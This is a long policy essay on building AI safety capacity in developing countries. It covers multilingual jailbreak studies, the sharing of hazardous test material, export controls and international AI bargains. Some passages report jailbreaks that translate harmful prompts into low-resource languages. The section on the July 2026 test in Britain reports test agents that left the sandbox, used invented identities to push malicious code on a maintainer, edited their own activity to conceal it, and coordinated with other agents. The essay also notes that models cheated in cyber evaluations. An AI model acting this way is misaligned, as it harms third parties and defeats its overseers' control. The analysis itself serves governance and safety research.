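The chatbot example concerns honest questions, but researchers have more often studied whether safeguards stop harmful requests in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training. In the best-known study, from 2023, researchers translated harmful requests into such languages and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for widely used languages. They counted a request as successful if it worked in any one of several languages. *LLM Safety Alignment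 in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, still cites the figure, but GPT-4 is long out of date.

Newer studies disagree about how large the gap is. *LSR* (2026) compared matched harmful prompts in English and four West African languages, and found that refusals fell from about 90 percent in English to between 35 and 55 percent in the others. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini refused 46 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English.

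By contrast, *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found few harmful answers. The researchers tested several models with an existing set of harmful prompts in English and four low-resource languages, and read every response themselves. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10 percent of the time, at 17.4 percent in isiZulu and 13.0 percent in Kiswahili. Every model did best in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant for individual models. The researchers concluded that translation alone no longer gets past most models' safeguards.

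Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies counted. Refusing less often is not the same as giving harmful help, because a model may fail to refuse and then produce nonsense:

*harmful answers = share not refused × share of those answers that would really help*

A model might refuse 90 percent of harmful requests in English and give useful help with 90 percent of the rest. Its harmful rate, the share of harmful requests that get useful help, would be 10 percent × 90 percent, or 9 percent. In a language it barely understands, the model might refuse only 45 percent and give useful help with 15 percent of the rest. Its harmful rate would then be about 8 percent, close to the English rate even though it refuses half as often. If a later version learned the language well enough to give useful help with 80 percent of the requests it didn't refuse, and still refused only 45 percent, the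 harmful rate would rise to 44 percent.

On this account, low harm in a language today is weak evidence that the next model will be safe in it. The Yoruba study supports this reading. Its researchers found that low measured harm often reflected poor comprehension, and they recommended reporting comprehension alongside any safety score. They also found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash understood all three languages well and resisted most attacks in each, so a model can improve in a language without becoming less safe in it.

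Poor comprehension can't explain everything, though. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found that, across ten languages, models tended to give more unsafe answers in the languages where they were less accurate (a correlation of −0.70). If not understanding a request usually made a model harmless, those languages should have had fewer unsafe answers. Anthropic's Sonnet was an exception, as English was among its least safe languages.

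*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a test of two open-weight models by evaluators from nine members of an international network of government testing bodies, including Kenya. The evaluators gave the models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. When prompts tried to talk the models out of their safeguards, at least one model responded acceptably only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Scarce training text can't fully explain these results, because Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a Kenyan agency could reduce its risk considerably just by choosing the better one.

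In the same exercise, some answers opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. An automated grader can easily misread such an answer, so the evaluators used the human judgement wherever it differed from the AI grader's. The Yoruba researchers went further and concluded that AI judges cannot yet replace native speakers in the languages they studied. If they are right, the nurses' 120 hours of work would be hard to automate.

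Several of the models in these studies are old. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have released several generations since. Current frontier models may well do better, but a company selling a cheap chatbot to a small country has an incentive to build it on an older, cheaper model.

### The UN panel's brief on capacity

The main message of the UN panel's brief on AI capacity-building, published on 22 November 2026, was that countries need not build frontier models. They can use existing systems, adapt open ones or build their own, and should choose according to the problem, their resources and their national priorities (Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026)). The panel also said that data and the rules for managing them have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment.

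Test questions are a good example. Once the Jamaican nurses have written theirs, the ministry can use them on every health chatbot a company offers it, as long as the questions stay secret. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the panel found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages and recommended test sets developed with native speakers. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed to the same problem in African languages and Caribbean creoles (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). He has also proposed a global fund for AI capacity.

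The panel was too optimistic when it said that countries developing narrower systems or adapting open-weight models could "sidestep many AI risks". A clinic that uses a small tool to read X-rays avoids the risks of an all-purpose chatbot, but someone elsewhere can still attack it using a more capable model. In December 2025 hackers used Anthropic's Claude to attack Mexican government agencies and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to the World Bank. Mexico could not have prevented the attack by choosing different AI systems for its own use.

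### Institutes and response teams

Most of the governments that set up AI institutes early were rich. Britain opened the first in November 2023, building on a task force that had £100 million in initial funding, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024.

An international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were the European Union and nine countries: Britain, France, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Kenya was the only member country the World Bank did not class as high-income. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

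Among other developing countries, India began with testing and Brazil with regulation. In January 2025, India announced an AI safety institute that spreads the work among universities and research bodies instead of building one large laboratory. The government then decided to rely mainly on existing law, so Indian evaluators may find faults that no AI-specific law covers. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 tasked the data protection authority with coordinating other regulators, but a regulator on this model would have to get its evidence from elsewhere.

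The gap in cyber response is easier to count, but the usual figure can mislead. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries only six. He was citing a World Bank comparison that goes back to *Digital First Responders* (de Salins and Collett, 2024). In that comparison, high-income countries host more than 500 teams, while six low-income *countries* have a team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the main international association. Those six countries could have more than six teams between them, and other low-income countries may have teams outside FIRST. Many of the 500 probably protect a single firm, since FIRST's members include companies such as Google, Airbus and Samsung (SecurityBrief, *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence*, 2026). Some countries may also have joined FIRST since the 2024 note.

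Even with the corrected figure, about three-quarters of the 26 countries that the World Bank classed as low-income in 2024 had no team in FIRST. Using FIRST's figures for that year, the World Bank (2025) reported that 5 of the 22 countries in Western and Central Africa and 10 of the 26 in Eastern and Southern Africa had at least one working team. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has been helping to set up national teams in six countries, including the Bahamas, Suriname and The Gambia (ITU).

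### Getting faults fixed

Rich countries and well-funded companies also struggle to act on what they find. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI models have discovered. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a repair rate of about 4 percent, though the true rate may be higher because some reports were recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without the ledger showing it. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but it hasn't given maintainers, many of them volunteers, more time to repair them.

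A government that tests AI products could likewise find faults faster than anyone repairs them. Jamaica's ministry can't repair the chatbot itself, and the company may see little reason to spend money on a language with about three million speakers. The ministry has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can make payment depend on the chatbot passing the test. The World Bank recommends that governments use their buying power in this way and apply existing laws to unsafe AI systems where markets fail to protect people.

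The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants governments to be able to cut off a model in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said at the Barbados summit. That would work for a system the government buys or licenses. But if Jamaicans download a health chatbot themselves, the ministry has no contract to cancel. Jamaica would need a regulator with legal power over the product and a way to enforce an order against a company that may have no office in the country.

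## Which parts of AI safety capacity could spread dangerous capabilities

The 600 health questions in the Jamaican example would not help anyone plan an attack. Sharing a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could, because evaluators need to know what a correct answer looks like to grade it. Nuclear aid also varied in risk. It included crop irradiation, but also the fuel-cycle projects whose recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes.

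The risk of sharing a part of AI safety capacity depends on how much it adds to what an attacker can already get and whether the owner can take it back after somebody misuses it. A server that anybody can rent by the hour adds very little, however powerful it is. Owners can withdraw access they gave through a login, but they can't take back files that people have downloaded.

### Sorting the parts

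| Part | Help to an attacker | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Local-language tests | Almost none | They consist of ordinary questions from patients, farmers or bank customers |
| Incident reporting | Almost none | It records failures that have already happened |
| Cyber response teams | Almost none | Their work is to contain attacks and restore systems |
| Computing power | Depends on the amount and who controls it | A lender can ration hosted machines but not chips it has given away |
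| Access to strong models | Depends on the form | An owner can watch and end hosted access but can't recall a copied model |
| Detailed biological or cyber test material | Serious | It contains answers that experts have checked |
| Models without model safeguards | Serious | They help with harmful requests |
| Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities | Serious | They work equally well for an attacker |

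The low-risk parts still need some care. If a Kenyan evaluator finds a Kiswahili phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards, attackers could use it until the developer fixes the fault. The evaluator can send the phrasing to the developer and publish only the failure rate. Incident reports about unrepaired flaws need the same treatment. These risks justify delaying publication, but not refusing to train anyone. Much of the general software for running tests is already public. The UK's AI Security Institute released its testing framework, Inspect, in April 2024 and dozens of ready-made evaluations that November.

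Sharing computing power becomes riskier as the amount grows. Refusing a health ministry the single server it needs to test a chatbot would not hinder attackers, because they can rent the same machine. But AISI found that letting AI agents use more computing power on a task changed their measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and an attacker with a large budget would presumably benefit too. A lender can reduce this risk by keeping the machines and approving large jobs one at a time.

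The safest form of model access to share is the ordinary public version, since attackers can use it too. Access before release adds some risk, but not much if the model's safeguards are on and the owner can see what the evaluators do. Turning the safeguards off lets evaluators learn far more about what the model can do, but it also makes a stolen account far more dangerous. Sharing the trained parameters is the riskiest form, because the recipient can copy them and remove any remaining protections.

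Evaluators need the hazardous parts of safety capacity to draw out a model's full abilities, and attackers would want them for the same reason. A test that stops when the model refuses measures only its safeguards, so evaluators switch the safeguards off, give the model tools and many attempts, and look for its best result. An institute that can't do this will tend to underestimate models and wrongly reassure its government. Evaluators also need skill to interpret the scores, since AISI found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

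The nuclear precedent is of limited help here. The IAEA could refuse to supply enrichment and reprocessing technology in 1977 because cancer clinics need neither. An AI evaluator checking for biological weapons risks does need hazardous material. A simple ban on sharing that material would prevent developing countries from checking for the worst dangers themselves, so they would have to rely on others to check and report the results.

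### Getting the result without the part

Hosted access is the most familiar way to do this. The host gives evaluators accounts, records their queries, limits what each account can do and closes any that are misused. GovAI, a British research organisation, judged in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that sharing access might be relatively easy to arrange if it is carefully governed to prevent malicious use.

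This arrangement makes the recipient less independent. A developer that hosts the test can read the questions, which is a problem for a ministry that wants to keep them secret. The host can also replace the model with a newer version halfway through a study, or end access after an embarrassing result. A contract can reduce some of these risks, for example by fixing the version and the notice period, but a small country may struggle to enforce it. Its staff also learn to question a model but not to run one, so they would have to start again if access ended.

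A trusted body can instead run the hazardous tests and report only the scores. This already happens to some extent. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and announced that it trails the leading closed American models in cyber ability. Any government can act on that finding without seeing the tests.

A government that receives only a score from a trusted body gains almost no know-how, and it can't check the score or ask follow-up questions. For example, it might want to know whether a model gives more dangerous help in Yoruba than in English, but the trusted body may have tested only in English. It may also suspect bias when American and British institutes grade a Chinese model. One partial check is to submit the same model twice under different names and compare the scores, which would expose careless testing but not a test that consistently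 measures the wrong thing.

Vetted staff would learn much more, because they would run the tests themselves, either at home under supervision or on secondment to an established institute. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, proposes similar vetted access for scientists. It would sort the tools by risk and set criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify them. OpenAI took a comparable approach with its Astra model, which it said had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

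Somebody has to decide which foreign experts can be trusted with training, and they could easily use nationality as a shortcut. The supplier's government can also refuse trainees visas, which the G-77 complained about in nuclear training. Secrecy rules might forbid a Kenyan expert from telling her own ministry some of what she learned. Some of the best trainees may not return home, as happened in Yugoslavia. Nobody can take the skills back from those who do return, so vetting has to come before training.

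A regional facility would give recipients more control. Several countries could share one secure building with its own computers, vetted staff and test material. It could do work that institutes in London or Washington are unlikely to do well, such as testing for dangerous capabilities in Kiswahili or Hausa. The other countries would still depend on the host state, and developers might refuse to place their strongest models there. Keeping the hazardous material in one place would also make the facility a more attractive target for attack.

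### The July 2026 test in Britain

Even a well-funded institute can lose control of a hazardous test. In July 2026 AISI gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it connected them to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

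According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions that AISI counted, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents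 found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody was monitoring the test itself while it ran. Some faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

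AISI cautioned that the agents may have believed they were still in a simulation, and that the conditions were unlike those in which the public uses these models. This is fair, but a hazardous test has to create such conditions. AISI concluded that testers should justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, monitor runs as they happen, and limit in advance what a misbehaving model could reach. In a follow-up investigation, AISI (2026) added that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

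Other testers have had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that one outside partner had built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. Anthropic learned of the fourth only after finding that it had missed some transcripts. It then searched a broader set of roughly 481 million and found no others as serious. A regional facility would need to be able to do this kind of review, or have an agreement with someone who can.

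IAEA officials screen for recipients with bad intentions. AISI had good intentions and expert staff, so vetting it more thoroughly would not have prevented these incidents. A body that shares hazardous tests would have to inspect the facility as well as the applicant. The incidents are not a reason to avoid helping a ministry test a medical chatbot, because that testing needs neither open internet access nor a model with its safeguards removed.

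### How much time withholding buys

All these arrangements burden the recipient, and the burden is justified only if attackers can't easily get the same help elsewhere. Open-weight models are the obvious alternative source. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its developer released the weights in November. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

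The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level that closed models had reached six to seven months before. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. AISI had reported a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

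The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, puts it at roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the real gap. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Attackers may therefore be further behind than the three-month figure suggests, though probably by months, not years.

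The case against withholding starts from those numbers. If attackers can download a model almost as strong a few months later, denying a friendly government access achieves little. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an English-speaking intelligence alliance, as an admission that nobody can now restrict strong offensive abilities to benign users. Model safeguards offer no protection once somebody has the weights. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

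Open models can also do real damage already. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued that even an accidental public release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 would have sped up existing harm without transforming it. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and that little seemed to have changed in the month after its release. A wave of serious software flaws that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely kept to his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming.

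His evidence fits the opposite view equally well. Software companies had months between the announcement of Mythos and the release of GLM-5.3 to find and fix flaws, so the calm may show that the delay worked. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. These companies sell AI and security products, but they also have to repair their own systems.

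A delay is worth only as much as defenders do with it. Suppose that a flaw affects many computers, and that defenders repair half of the remaining ones in each period of *h* months. Then

*share still exposed = (1/2)^(delay ÷ h)*

| Time to repair half (*h*) | Still exposed after 3 months | Still exposed after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% |
| 24 months | 92% | 84% |

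A company with a good security team might be near the top row, while a hospital with old computers and nobody to update them might be near the bottom. A six-month delay would almost remove the danger for the company but barely reduce it for the hospital. If so, withholding helps poorer countries mainly when somebody also pays for response teams and repairs, which are among the safest things to share.

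Withholding test material from an institute in Kenya, for example, delays an attacker only if the attacker would have got it through that institute. As open-weight models spread, restricting access to closed models becomes less useful. But protecting the methods for drawing out a model's abilities may become more important, because many more people now have a capable model to use them on.

In biology, withholding individual tools is getting harder. AISI found that removing dangerous data before training an open-weight protein model was effective, but that further training might undo it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that coding agents can do that further training, and recommends that developers verify their users as well. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises the possibility that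 agents will also find substitutes for a restricted tool. Verifying users protects only tools the developer still hosts, so neither removing data nor verifying users would help with a tool that is already public or that an agent can rebuild.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent case from computer security comes close to the ideal conditions for withholding. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them, and they did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

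They could withhold the methods because defenders don't need them. The American standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist future quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the old standards' weaknesses. A bank or a ministry can protect itself by switching to them without knowing how to attack the old ones. Both companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027, from a date several years away.

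Rival researchers still learned from the announcement that there is a weakness to find, which makes the search more attractive. The companies acknowledged that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If other laboratories are about as far behind as the open-weight figures suggest, organisations that switch by mid-2027 may have just enough time, but slower ones may not.

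Other governments had to take much of this on trust. The public statement did not name the affected algorithms, so a central bank could not use it to decide which systems to fix first. Sharing the methods would have been dangerous, but sending engineers to find and replace the old cryptography in a country's payment system would not help an attacker. For most developing countries, that help would be more useful than an explanation of the mathematics.

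### Joining access to non-proliferation

Researchers have begun to combine sharing and restriction in a single design. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, has three pillars: redistributing AI's economic gains, transferring technology and building capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also describes what poorer countries would need in place before they could benefit, and specific mechanisms for sharing.

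The second and third pillars conflict mainly over strong models and hazardous tests, where every method that protects against misuse also makes the recipient more dependent on others. A country could receive test scores for ten years without becoming able to produce them itself. Local tests, incident reporting and response teams build capacity without spreading anything dangerous, so donors could start on them before governments agree on how to control the rest.

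Critics of AI benefit-sharing in general, rather than this framework in particular, think its purpose may be to make recipient countries dependent. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns against approaches in which the United States shares AI to reinforce its own dominance. These might get results sooner, but they risk concentrating power further in the United States and China and leaving other countries with little autonomy or leverage. GovAI lists technological self-determination among the usual motives for sharing, and doubts that money alone would satisfy it.

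The objection is strongest on the question of who decides which parts are hazardous. States and companies that own the strongest models have a commercial reason to make the list of hazardous parts long, and they can cite secrecy when asked to justify an entry. A recipient could reasonably demand a say in the list, and a reason and a review date for each refusal. Because open-weight models are only months behind the strongest ones, a restriction on model access could be out of date within a year.

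## What each side could offer in an AI bargain

Most developing countries have no company that builds frontier models, so they have little to give up. If Malawi promised not to train a dangerous AI system, it would lose nothing and make nobody much safer. The governments and companies that control frontier models and the chips they run on would have no reason to offer anything in return.

Most of the countries that signed the NPT were not about to build a bomb either, but their promises still had value, partly because so many countries made them. Brown and Kaplow's lower estimate was a 0.14 percent chance that a country would start a weapons programme in a given year. At that rate, a hundred countries would start one or two programmes in ten years, and nobody could say beforehand which countries they would be. The promises also reassured neighbours who might have started programmes out of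 fear. Inspections gave outsiders a record of what was normal in each country, which made changes easier to notice.

The IAEA also has a less demanding arrangement, called a small quantities protocol, for countries that have almost nothing to inspect. The country accepts the full safeguards agreement, but most of the inspection rules are suspended until it acquires more than a little nuclear material or decides to build a nuclear facility. About a hundred countries have had one. Saudi Arabia asked to end its protocol in 2024, as it prepared to start its first research reactor. An AI agreement could copy this, with duties that begin only when a country gets a large data centre.

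The comparison is weaker on timing and control. A country needs years to build a reactor or an enrichment plant, but a company can fill a new building with AI chips in months, and a criminal group can run a downloaded model without the local government knowing. So what a country allows on its territory matters more than what its government plans to build.

### What developing countries could offer

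| Offer | Value to the holders | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for data centres on its soil | Nobody can escape regulation by moving a risky training run there | Countries with cheap power, land or capital |
| Control of chip re-exports | Fewer smuggled chips | Chip buyers and trading hubs |
| Adoption of common tests | Companies can test once for many markets | Any country with a regulator |
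| Incident reports | Early warning of faults and attacks | Any country that collects them |
| Local-language test data | Companies find failures they would otherwise miss | Countries whose languages have little digital text |
| Market access | Sales | Large markets, or small ones acting together |
| Votes | Support for rules at the UN and in standards bodies | Every country |

The first two offers are worth the most to the holders, but few countries can make them. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommended that the United States keep working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with measures to ensure that neither overtakes the American lead in computing power. That condition protects a commercial and military lead, so a host could reasonably ask for more in return for accepting it than for guarding model files. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wanted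 the United States to do more to stop chip smuggling to China and to use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone re-exporting high-performance American AI chips.

Incident reports are easier to provide, and more countries could offer them. The same model often serves users in many countries, so a fault that a Nigerian bank discovers may also affect a bank in Ohio. Test data in local languages would also help developers, unless the country had already published its questions.

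The value of developing countries' votes is harder to judge. According to Global Issues, 135 leaders mentioned AI in their speeches at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. At the end of the Bridgetown summit in November, Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a multilateral framework for AI risks, allAfrica reported. Developing countries have a majority in the Assembly, so any framework adopted there would need many of their votes. But the Assembly can't bind the companies or the two governments that matter most, and a vote given in return for aid may be a poor guide to what the government will do at home.

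### What the holders could offer

GovAI sorts the possible benefits into three groups: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the money that AI earns. The resources include computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of methods. The money could take the form of cash transfers, shares in AI companies or a global development fund. GovAI focused mainly on economic development, and some of the obstacles it found matter less for testing. For example, only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, which limits how many could use an AI tutor, but a national testing institute needs only one good connection. Keeping staff may be harder. GovAI cites an estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there, so a training programme also needs to create jobs.

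GovAI points out that a country that has planned around a benefit may end up worse off if the holder withdraws it. Holders worry that a recipient will break its promises and keep what it received, and most ways of protecting one side increase the risk to the other.

| What the holder shares | If the recipient breaks its promises | If the holder backs out |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to a model | The holder closes the account | The recipient loses the model at once |
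| Cloud computing credits | The holder stops them | The recipient keeps its data and results |
| Chips | The recipient keeps them | The recipient keeps them but may get no repairs or replacements |
| Model files | The recipient keeps copies | The recipient keeps copies but gets no updates |
| Training in ordinary testing | The recipient keeps the skills | The recipient keeps the skills |
| Money paid in instalments | The holder stops paying | The recipient keeps what it has received |

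Training in ordinary testing is the best place to start, because neither side loses much if the other breaks its word. The training has to be help that the country would not have got anyway. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) criticises an American export programme on this point, warning against using it to approve deals that industry would pursue regardless. The ozone fund's accounting would have excluded such deals.

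### What the holders could give up

The nuclear-armed states also accepted a restraint. Under Article VI of the NPT, all parties must pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The article includes no numerical targets, deadline or inspections. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, retired weapons after the Cold War. Their last treaty limiting long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

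The non-nuclear states had some leverage at first, because the NPT was due to run for only 25 years and they could refuse to renew it. In 1995 they gave up that leverage by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely. In return they got political commitments, including a promise to finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Governments finished the test ban, but it has never entered into force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

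An AI agreement could avoid this by including specific promises from the holders and an expiry date. A promise of "working towards responsible limits" would be as vague as Article VI, but outsiders could check a promise to test every new frontier model in ten African languages before release, starting in 2028. Recipients could agree to five-year terms and refuse to renew if the holders did not keep their promises.

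Holders could also submit their models to independent tests, warn other countries quickly about serious incidents and give notice before cutting off access. The first two have some political support. French president Emmanuel Macron said after talks in Paris that the participants, about 50 people including heads of government and laboratory leaders, backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, 2026).

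### Chips for Peace

The proposal closest to the nuclear bargain is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Under this proposal, the United States and its democratic allies would lead a group that most countries could join. Members would make three commitments.

1. They would regulate frontier AI at home. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and governments would monitor the largest computing providers to find out who was training such models. Models without dangerous capabilities would fall outside the agreement.
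2. The countries that gain most from AI would have to share the benefits, especially with members in the global South. Recipients could choose among subsidised model access, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash.
3. Members would keep high-risk models, and the chips for building them, from non-members, mainly through export controls and better security.

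The United States and its allies in Asia and Europe have leverage because, as O'Keefe notes, they contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. An international body would inspect members, members would review each other, and a country that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software.

O'Keefe raises several objections himself. AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them would block more harmless activity. Nobody has shown how to verify, at an acceptable cost, what large computers are doing. Governments may go easy on their own leading companies, especially if the military wants the models. Members may not pay for the scheme, and it would be much weaker if China could make its own advanced chips and stayed outside. He also warns that a recipient could leave and keep the chips or model files, and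 concludes that the benefits must be generous but protected against this.

The threat of losing frontier software is weaker now than in 2024, because an expelled country could download an open-weight model that is only months behind. But hardware still gives the group leverage. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

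Fairness is also a problem. O'Keefe wants likely recipients to be "in the driver's seat" in deciding which benefits would attract them, but the countries with the chips would decide who stays in the bargain. He suggests procedures to restrain the more powerful members but doesn't specify them. A recipient would probably want those procedures written before it joined.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) draws on aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well countries regulate their airlines, and other governments can bar airlines from countries that fail. Trager and colleagues propose a similar body, the International AI Organization, to certify that countries have adopted the agreed rules and can enforce them. Each country's own regulator would deal with the companies. This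 should worry the holders less than having foreign inspectors in their laboratories.

Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. To be certified, a country would also have to write these bans into its own law. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes a political decision, which each government would rather leave to the others. Under this scheme, the ban would apply automatically unless governments acted to stop it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a large market left, others might follow and the automatic bans could collapse.

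They give three kinds of licence as examples of what the rules might contain. For example, developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need one. The two thresholds are fairly consistent. A chip that was advanced in 2023 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 1,000 of them running at 40 percent of that speed would reach 10²⁴ in about 29 days. A licensed data centre would have to account for its chips, protect the models it stores, refuse unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

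Small countries could ask the new organisation to monitor companies for them. Their own governments would impose any penalties but would not have to build a technical agency first. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to a lift company's, because people would trust a certificate less if the building's owner had signed it. ICAO also offers a good precedent for helping before punishing. After its auditors found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and three other countries hosted donated courses.

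The import ban is the weakest part. AI helps to write software and run offices almost everywhere, so nearly any product could count as made with AI, even coffee from a cooperative that uses a chatbot for its accounts. Customs officers would need a much narrower rule, perhaps covering only AI services themselves. The threat would also be weaker against the United States, whose AI services few countries could give up, than against a small uncertified state. Trager and colleagues cite evidence that treaties with trade or financial enforcement work better, but that evidence comes from treaties that governments signed, so it can't show whether they would sign this one.

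### A data-centre host and a small importer

The participation condition, which weighs joining against a country's best alternative, gives different answers for different countries. The figures here are invented.

One country earns $500 million a year from data centres that use chips from the holders. Under the agreement, it would have to check its customers, guard model files and stop chips from leaving. This would cost it $100 million a year, including business lost when customers go elsewhere. The other country has no data centres and buys its AI services from abroad. It would spend $2 million a year on reports, tests and officials, and receive warnings and test results worth $1 million.

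| Country | Terms | Value of joining ($ million a year) | Value of staying out ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Holders sell chips to everyone | 400 | 500 |
| Host | Holders sell only to members, and rival chips would earn it 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Host | Holders sell only to members, and rival chips would earn it 450 | 400 | 450 |
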